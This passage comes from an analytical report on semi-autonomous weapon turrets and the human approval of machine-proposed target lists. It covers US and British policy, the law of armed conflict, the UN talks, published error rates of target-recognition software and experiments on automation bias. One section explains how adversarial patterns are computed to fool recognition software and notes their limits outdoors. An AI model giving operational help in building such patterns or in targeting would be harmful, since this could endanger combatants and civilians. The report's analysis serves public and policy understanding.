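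Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review unless they also have an autonomous mode. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers, provided the weapons target objects, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming. The table applies these rules to some possible turrets and robots.

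| Arrangement | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Gunner approves one target at a time | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gunner approves five displayed targets at once | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Officer approves an attack on one particular tank formation | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Officer approves an attack on any tank of one model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Turret shoots down drones attacking a crewed base while an operator watches | Autonomous | No |
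| Turret shoots at people approaching the same base while an operator watches | Autonomous | Yes |

The first three rows show that a turret avoids one check required of autonomous weapons if a gunner must approve every list of targets. Before an autonomous weapon reaches the troops, the reviewing officials must verify that its controls and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement. The turret is exempt because the gunner's approval makes it semi-autonomous. The Army must still test it, train its crews and have lawyers review it, but no senior official outside the Army has to check whether the gunner can tell a good list from a bad one.

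The reviews also matter for Russell's second claim, that full autonomy is a short journey away. If the Army added an autonomous mode to a turret like ATLAS, it would generally have to submit the turret for review at the Pentagon, even if the change took one line of code. Officials there can approve the weapon, however, and in cases of urgent military need the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

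The reviews also begin fairly late. Formal development starts only after much of the early design work is done, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Jette planned to add the human controls last, and he could have carried out much of that plan as an experiment before the directive required anyone's signature.

Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit its use of waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in armed drone operations.

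### The Pentagon's rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and called for a review every year after that. The update is to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not instruct the Secretary to keep or drop the rule that an operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. It requires AI systems to be controllable but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a turret that picked its own targets while somebody watched could meet that definition.

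No updated directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. This is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The Secretary must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public, and the Pentagon had already quietly revised a related document that year.

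In April, the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on choosing targets but did not announce it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the text. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it anticipates future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements could be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine looks ahead, but the official's statement alone leaves out the change that planners expect.

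The remaining checks on semi-autonomous weapons are also under pressure. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September calls for lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memorandum does not change the existing rules on using counter-drone systems. Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that autumn, and by December its planners were working to near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

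In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, provided a little evidence on whether military programmes follow the written rules. It surveyed ten officials, each responsible for a different military AI project, about six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the officials had taken at least initial steps. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts.

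Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The 2021 principles are also guidance, not binding instructions. But Directive 3000.09 does require monitoring, to catch changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. An official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen cannot be sure of meeting that requirement either.

### British policy and the word "autonomous"

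The British government has long said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. How much this commits it to depends on how it defines "autonomous". In doctrine from 2017, the Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems that can understand higher-level intent and direction, and then work out for themselves how to achieve the desired result.

Russell argues that this definition makes the promise exclude almost nothing. The radar-hunting Harpy doesn't understand anyone's intent, so it isn't autonomous under the 2017 definition, even though it finds and attacks targets that no person has picked out. A robot that hunted tanks by their shape and heat wouldn't be autonomous either. The definition also sets the limit in a strange place, because Britain has promised not to build a machine that understands what its commander wants, and such a machine, if it ever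 existed, might well be safer to send out than a Harpy.

In 2022 the ministry adopted a different standard, "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean supervising the system in real time or controlling it by setting its operating limits. Approval by list easily meets this standard. So does approval by description, because an officer who specifies an area, a time limit and a type of target has set operating limits. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

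By 2026, Britain was debating whether to drop the requirement that a person choose each target. The 2022 wording already largely drops it, because a person who only sets the limits does not choose any particular target.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of the person who approves

The law of armed conflict applies to these weapons whatever a ministry calls them. Its main rules on targeting are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. This duty applies to the gunner or officer who approves a target group, not to the software.

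According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), attackers must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Each duty applies differently to the approval of a target group.

Distinction applies to individual people and objects, and the attacker has to do everything feasible to verify that each objective is military. An approval that covers five vehicles can comply if somebody has checked all five, or perhaps if the attacker has another sound basis for believing that all five are military. Giving the approval does not count as checking. The Protocol also forbids outright any bombardment of a town that treats several clearly separate military objectives in it as one. Five accurate shots at five vehicles would not break this rule, but an order that in effect made a whole village one target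 might.

Proportionality is easier to assess for a group. The rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Many governments hold that this means the advantage of the attack as a whole, so grouping targets can change the result. Suppose four of the five vehicles are in an empty field and the fifth is parked outside a clinic. An officer who considered only the fifth might decide that destroying it was not worth the likely deaths in the clinic. If the officer weighed those deaths against the advantage of destroying all five, the attack might seem acceptable. The duty to take precautions limits this, because attackers must choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians. The officer should normally take the fifth vehicle off the list or wait until it moves. To do this, the officer needs a display that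 shows the clinic and a way to approve the other four targets without the fifth.

The precautions depend heavily on the word "feasible", which roughly means practicable in the circumstances at the time. A crew under fire can do less checking than a staff officer with an hour to spare. An army could argue that careful review is not feasible with a turret built to engage targets three times faster, because there is no time for it. But the army chose that speed. If planning an attack includes deciding which weapon to send and how to set it up, then whoever sends a turret that leaves no time to check must answer for that choice too.

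Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, and the law protects people who surrender. If a vehicle's crew climbed out with their hands up after the first shot, a gunner watching through the sights would have to stop. But if nobody is watching and the software cannot recognise surrender, the duty can only take effect earlier, when someone decides whether to use such a weapon against vehicles with people inside.

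None of this legally requires a separate approval for each target. The law still requires more than the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person who selects a target group without really checking it may satisfy the definition and still violate the duty to verify. The law is also harder to enforce, since investigators would need to know what the person saw and what else was feasible in the few seconds available.

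### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the existing law needs additions. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and for a second ban on those that target human beings. For all other autonomous weapons it proposed limits of several kinds:

- **Target type:** for example, only objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks or radars.
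- **Area, duration and scale:** enough restriction for a person to exercise judgement over the specific attack.
- **Situation:** for example, only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** people who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

These limits mainly address approval by description. The limits on area and duration are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the choice of place mattered more than careful review. The limit on scale caps the damage if the software repeats a mistake.

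The limit on target type would severely restrict a turret like ATLAS if it ever fired without approval. The prototype's target list at Aberdeen included a pick-up truck and dummy infantry. A tank is military by nature, but a pick-up truck becomes a military objective only through its use. The proposed ban on targeting people would rule out infantry altogether. Tanks are harder to classify because they have crews, but on the usual reading, a weapon that looks for the vehicle targets an object.

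If a person really chooses each target on a list, the weapon is not autonomous under the Red Cross's definition, and the limits the Red Cross proposes do not apply. An army that can pass off a quick tap on a screen as a choice can therefore avoid all of those limits.

### The UN talks and the 2028 deadline

Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

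In September 2026 a group of governmental experts reached consensus on elements for a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. For target groups, the definition matters most. The June draft excludes weapons whose target or group of targets people have determined, in wording much like that of Directive 3000.09. If this exclusion survives into the final instrument, Jette's five-target turret will probably fall outside the rules. The rules would then cover weapons given rubber-stamped target lists only if determining a group required people to assess the targets, not just approve them.

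The convention's review conference discussed the elements in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and the last session ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

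Under the compromise, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told Anews and other outlets that this was a significant achievement and that the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument only a month before.

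This is progress since the previous review conference, in 2021. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations then, and the conference agreed only to consider proposals over ten days in 2022, if money allowed. The new mandate commits the experts to producing a text. But the consensus rule still applies in 2028, and the governments that opposed a binding treaty this time can do so again.

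Human Rights Watch has long recommended negotiating a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. That would remove the veto. But such a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of those bans.

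## Tests of target recognition software

The harm a careless approval can do depends on how often the software is wrong. Published tests measure this error rate fairly well, but mostly for vehicles and in less chaotic conditions than a battle.

### How testers measure recognition

Recognition has two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on radar images, calls them detection and classification. Detection finds the places in a large image where a target may be, and classification assigns each candidate to a category. The software can therefore miss a tank, report a rock as a possible target, or detect a truck and classify it as a tank.

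Detection probability is the share of real targets that the software reports. The false alarm rate is how often it reports something that isn't a target. Testers often count false alarms per image or per square kilometre, because an empty hillside has no definite number of things the software could mistake for a tank.

A confusion matrix shows which categories the software mixes up. Each row is a true category and each column is what the software reported. In this invented example, testers show the software 100 tanks and 100 trucks:

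| True object | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tanks | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 trucks | 8 | 85 | 7 |

Overall accuracy is the share of objects that the software labels correctly, in this test 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. It does not measure how often the software mistakes trucks for tanks, which is the error that matters most to a truck driver. If the software labelled only 2 trucks as tanks and overlooked 13, its accuracy would still be 87.5%, but a gun that fired at everything labelled "tank" would hit a quarter as many trucks.

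The software also gives each candidate a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more tanks but produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection probability against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Better software or clearer images can improve the whole curve, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. An army that counts on a person to catch mistakes has a reason to set it low, since an overlooked tank may kill the crew and a false alarm takes only a moment to review. If the review is a formality, a low threshold leads to more shots at the wrong targets.

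A threshold that works well one day may work badly the next. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather can help a car's camera system detect objects it would otherwise miss in fog, rain, snow or sand, for a stated increase in false alarms. It also points out that research on bad weather usually reports average precision, a score that summarises performance over many thresholds. This score is useful for comparing programs, but a gunner can't use it to work out how many mistakes to expect at his own turret's setting.

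### Recognising an object and judging a person

Each of these measures needs a correct answer to compare with the software's. Testers have one for vehicles because they parked the vehicles themselves. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, labels its images using ordinary photographs and a record of where each vehicle stood. Nobody has a similar record of whether a man in a street is a combatant, a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender.

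An object classifier doesn't measure any of those things. It can learn to find raised arms, but a soldier may raise his arms to wave to a friend, and a badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise them. A correct label on a pick-up truck also doesn't show whether it is carrying onions or a machine gun.

In the essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks that more data and computing power will not enable software to tell these cases apart, because soldiers infer intent from context and software only compares patterns. This may be too strong, since software could learn some of the same cues, but a high score for recognising objects is not evidence that it has.

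In June 2023, Russell told a House of Lords committee that proportionality and military necessity would be much harder to test in a laboratory than the ability to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, because they depend on the whole military situation (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He compared telling targets apart to things that developers already test. That comparison holds for tanks and radars, but it is much less convincing for people, whose status can change from one second to the next without any change in what they wear or carry.

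### The Air Force test of 2021 and the Maven figures of 2024

Two sets of figures come up constantly in arguments about military recognition software, and both are now old.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported on a test of an experimental US Air Force target recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

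Simpson gave no sample size, and because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, his account doesn't show which of them lowered the accuracy. The confidence figure is more troubling, because a threshold protects against errors only if confidence falls when accuracy does. In this test it evidently did not, so raising the threshold to 80% might have filtered out very little. A person who saw "90%" beside a picture would also have had less reason to check it.

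The other figures concern Maven, the Pentagon's main system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times was still quoting these figures in 2026. They are probably a poor guide to the current system, but officials have not published newer ones. The Cipher Brief quotes an official who judged Maven's good year by its speed and said that latency had improved by 80%. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's image recognition, has since drawn up formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them in Maven, according to MeriTalk. Accreditation means that someone inside the agency has looked at the models' error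 rates, but it doesn't make those rates public.

### New scenes, angles, weather and camouflage

Outsiders can best follow the progress of target recognition software in work on synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through cloud. ATLAS used an infrared camera on the ground, so its error rates would differ. The radar tests are still useful because they isolate one kind of change at a time.

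For more than 25 years the standard test has been MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Programs are trained on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizon and tested on images from 15 degrees, and they now score about 99%. *ATRNet-STAR* introduced a harder test, using radar images that a drone took of vehicles in five kinds of terrain and from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees above the horizon. The team tested ten classification programs, and the table gives the best accuracy any of them reached.

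| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a random split of the same collection) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Viewing angle raised from 15 to 30 degrees | 63.2% |
| Viewing angle raised from 15 to 60 degrees | 21.3% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 29.0% |
| Open ground in training; town, factory and woodland in the test | 33.6% |

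Guessing would give 2.5%, so the programs had learned something that carried over to the test. The test is also demanding, because many of the wrong answers may confuse one make of car with another, which would matter little for a turret meant to find tanks. But the 96.4% probably overstates the software's accuracy, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, and a random split puts some in the training set and the rest in the test set.

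In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a single-author preprint, Shaya (2026) tested which parts of an image the programs relied on. He blacked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving only the ground around it. A modern network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time on MSTAR, using only a thin frame of background, and 63.3% of the time on *ATRNet-STAR*. Much of a high score can therefore come from patterns in the ground where a particular vehicle happened to stand.

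This shortcut fails when the vehicle moves to new terrain. Shaya's network scored 96.8% on the terrain it had trained on and 22.8% on new terrain. Showing it only the vehicle raised its score on new terrain to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of its errors there. A larger model that other researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better and relied on the background even more.

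In another experiment, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and images of the other 10 from only one, then tested it at the angle where those 10 were missing. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, it recognised the missing types only 9% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. It did worse than when it had seen no vehicles from the test angle. The network could not answer "unknown", so for the missing types a reviewer would have seen a definite label, usually wrong, from a program that did fairly well on everything else. Shaya calls these wrong answers confident, but his tables count labels and do not give confidence scores. As a simple remedy, he suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever the software's library has nothing from a similar angle.

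Camouflage causes a smaller but still large drop in performance on photographs. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch defence research organisation, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on 303 web pictures of seven of those types under foliage, netting or special coverings that hide heat as well as colour. The detector's mean average precision, which combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. These were close-up pictures in which a person could generally see the vehicle clearly. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar vehicles apart, such as one tank from another.

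Stein and colleagues then had an image generator paint camouflage onto some of the training pictures. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss, and performance on uncovered vehicles did not suffer. Their test set was small and they tried only one detector, but the result suggests that developers can repair a good part of a known weakness before the enemy exploits it. Camouflage also seems to hamper automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company makes semi-autonomous drones there, told Military Times, in an article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. That is a manufacturer's estimate, and he considers such targeting effective against an enemy who isn't hiding.

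The best public evidence on weather comes from civilian driving. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested several kinds of detector, trained only on clear daytime scenes, in fog, rain, snow and at night. Performance dropped in all of them, by as much as 62.9% at night. Infrared cameras would avoid part of the problem with darkness, and a developer would normally train on night scenes too.

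Recognition software in late 2026 is therefore very good in conditions like those it was trained on. It can lose more than half of its accuracy when the ground or the viewing angle changes, and camouflage lowered the TNO detector's score by about a third. Military programs trained on secret data may do better, as may the largest general-purpose AI models, which none of these tests included. But any armies that have better results have not published them, and the public evidence doesn't support a general figure such as "95% accurate" for a weapon that may be used anywhere.

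### Patterns designed to fool the software

An adversarial pattern is designed to make recognition software misidentify an object, whereas ordinary camouflage is designed to hide a vehicle from people and only incidentally interferes with software. Someone who has a copy of the recognition program can calculate which small changes to an image would most lower the program's score for "tank", make those changes, and repeat until the program reports something else. To make a pattern that works on a real object, the designer repeats the calculation for many distances, angles and kinds of light, then prints the result.

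Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a program had classified a plastic turtle as a rifle after researchers put markings on it. He said an army that knew the enemy's recognition algorithm could print a pattern on a tank that made the algorithm classify it as an ostrich or a penguin. It could also print patterns on lampposts so that a weapon would classify them as tanks and attack them. Copies of the recognition code would therefore be extremely valuable to the other side.

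Human approval helps with only one of these tricks, the one that makes the software report a false target. A gunner who looks at a picture of a lamppost labelled "tank" can easily reject it. If the software takes a tank for an ostrich, the tank never appears on the list for the gunner to review. Only a crew that keeps searching on its own would find it, which is a good argument for the independent scanning that Reago wanted. Decoys are also a particular danger when a person approves targets by description, because the weapon finds them after the person has decided.

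How well such patterns work outdoors is less certain than Russell's examples suggest. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that most earlier vehicle patterns lost strength in very bright or dim light, fog or rain, although its own design held up better. The strongest-looking result, a 100% success rate in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), came from a test that used a projector and too few images for the usual performance score to be reliable. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns closer to ordinary military camouflage but expressly makes no claim of physical stealth. Russell's mechanism is real, but these experiments do not show that it can hide a full-size tank in the field, especially from a turret whose code the enemy hasn't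 stolen.

### Whether stressed soldiers make more mistakes

Jette defended his turret partly by arguing that soldiers under extreme stress may make more mistakes than a machine with the right settings. Soldiers do make many mistakes. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant just after a firefight.

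Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths (24%) in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. One reason, according to an Army major quoted in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999), was that American weapons could kill at ranges where their crews could not tell friend from foe, a problem that has little to do with stress.

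These numbers are shares of casualties, so they can't be compared with the software's error rate. Nobody counted how often a soldier looked at a civilian and correctly held fire. The Gulf War percentage was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. With the same 35 deaths in a war in which 1,000 Americans died, the share would have been 3.5%.

The human mistakes also differ from the ones that software tests measure. A classifier would have correctly labelled the farmer in the ditch as a person, but the sniper was wrong about his status. Software that recognises vehicles well might have prevented some of the friendly fire in the Gulf, where crews confused one armoured vehicle with another at long range, but the vehicle tests give no reason to think it would have prevented the sniper's mistake.

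Ramos's mistake fits Jette's description of a soldier under stress. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, but it was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions in what he was hearing, but he does not conclude that it should have made the decision. Exhaustion may have contributed, though his information was also wrong, and software using the same reports could have selected the same position.

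The 2024 Maven figures are the only direct comparison here between people and a military system, and the people did better. But they were intelligence analysts, whose work is very different from that of a gunner in a tank under attack. A proper test of Jette's claim would show the same scenes to tired, hurried soldiers and to the software, in places where the software had not been trained. Researchers already know how to test the soldiers. DRDC Toronto (2009), a Canadian defence laboratory, had people play infantry soldiers in a simulation and asked them to shoot only the enemy, while the experimenters varied how reliable the clues were. The comparison also matters to buyers, because the National Academies expect users to judge military AI against how well the job was done before they had it.

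Until somebody publishes such a test, Jette's claim is plausible for identifying vehicles at long range in familiar conditions but unproven for judging people. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, but his claim also assumes that its settings are correct. Settings that are right on a desert range may be wrong in a town, and the crew may not find out until the turret has nominated the wrong vehicles.

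### What a test range leaves out

An Army collection of infrared videos is typical of test-range data. According to *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020), Reago's night-vision laboratory filmed military and civilian vehicles by day and night, at distances from 900 to 5,000 metres. In each video the vehicle drives in two full circles, so the software can learn from every side of it. An enemy crew would try to avoid showing every side of their vehicle.

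The more realistic *ATRNet-STAR* collection also has gaps. Its drone flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. The team kept the vehicles a set distance apart and could not label some that trees or buildings hid too well. Those unlabelled vehicles are probably the ones most like targets in combat.

Rare mistakes are hard to measure even on a good range. If the software is tested on 300 different civilian vehicles and wrongly flags none, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 different vehicles without a mistake. Filming one truck 3,000 times is not enough, because the software may have learned to recognize only that truck. The share of nominations that are wrong also depends on the amount of civilian traffic, as calculated earlier, and a range has only as much as the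 testers arrange.

The enemy's reaction is the hardest thing to reproduce in a test. Russell gave the committee an example from banking, in which a lender tests a new loan carefully and then loses money because the loan attracts different customers from the ones in the test. Similarly, once enemy crews learned what a turret looked for, they would cover their vehicles differently, park beside civilian ones or put out decoys, and the accuracy measured before the war would no longer apply. Russell suggested very large, realistic simulations in which a hostile team tries to make the software fail. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that if a weapon keeps learning after it enters service, its own behaviour will change as well, so a certificate from the range may soon be out of date.

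Most of these tests also score the software alone, without a gunner, whereas in the arrangement Jette described, a wrong nomination can kill someone only after a person accepts it.

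## Experiments on people who approve a machine's proposals

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people catch the mistakes of a machine that is usually right. They began with aircraft cockpits, where computers were taking over the monitoring of engines, fuel and navigation. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a gunner approves a farm vehicle labelled "tank". In an *omission error*, a person misses something because the machine did not report it, such as a real tank that never appeared on the gunner's display.

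### Following an aid that is sometimes wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, the final report of a NASA research project. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on their aircraft's symbol, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges were always accurate.

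Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

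The aid still helped overall because it was right so often. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless presented the results as a warning about cockpit design.

The students responded correctly to 94% of the events for which the aid gave correct instructions and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. The ratio of these rates, about 1.4, is a rough measure of how much their checking helped. The careful reviewer in the earlier example had a ratio of 3.6, and approval that is a pure formality has a ratio of 1. In the quieter area of that example, reviewers like these students would raise the odds that a target is valid from 4.5:1 to about 6.5:1, so 13% of the approved targets would be wrong instead of 18%. The comparison is loose because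 a student could also respond to a gauge without reading the instruction.

On average, the students guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, reported automation bias in people who redirected simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to new, urgent targets. The bias appeared when the software recommended a single course of action. This gives some support to Sharkey's distinction between choosing from a list and approving the program's choice.

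### Approval and veto

Researchers on drone control distinguish *management by consent*, in which software proposes an action and waits for approval, from *management by exception*, in which it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. In 2002, Heath Ruff and colleagues compared the two with manual control. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets, using software whose advice was right either always or 95% of the time. Management by consent had clear advantages over both alternatives, but the experiment was too small to measure the difference precisely.

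In a later simulation, each person managed four drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. This time, management by exception produced the best performance on several measures, but operators who used it also showed signs of automation bias. An army that judged the system by the number of targets destroyed on time might therefore choose the arrangement in which people check the software least.

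A veto also makes it harder to verify that a person was paying attention. A gunner who has to press a switch before each shot leaves a record of pressing it, even if carelessly. With a veto, a supervisor who studies a target and lets the attack proceed leaves the same record as one who has fallen asleep. Baum and Laux point out that an attentive supervisor's inaction has no causal effect on that outcome, although it still matters because the supervisor would have stopped a bad one.

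More automation can also slow the whole process down. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviewed several years of experiments for the US Air Force. In one, people chose routes for one or three simulated drones with different amounts of automation. They took longer when the automation was high, because they spent time checking an aid they knew was imperfect. Crews who check ATLAS's proposals properly may likewise lose some of the speed the Army wants from it.

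### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, conducted with about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

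Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. Their willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. The estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background, 25% near the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and may trust it without knowing its weaknesses.

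The 23% includes changes toward both right and wrong answers, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Participants also identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser that has "undergone extensive testing", while a trained gunner should have better grounds for disagreeing.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a person could check the answer by eye, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong advice from the AI, compared with 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

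The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while this made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and AI may explain the results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways: they scored 77% in practice, against 52%, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common.

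This is the most encouraging result for Jette's side of the argument, because it suggests that at least some future officers can resist bad advice when they can see the evidence. But the cadets answered as part of a 12-minute survey, for a small amount of course credit, and were not under fire.

### A robot's advice on whether to kill

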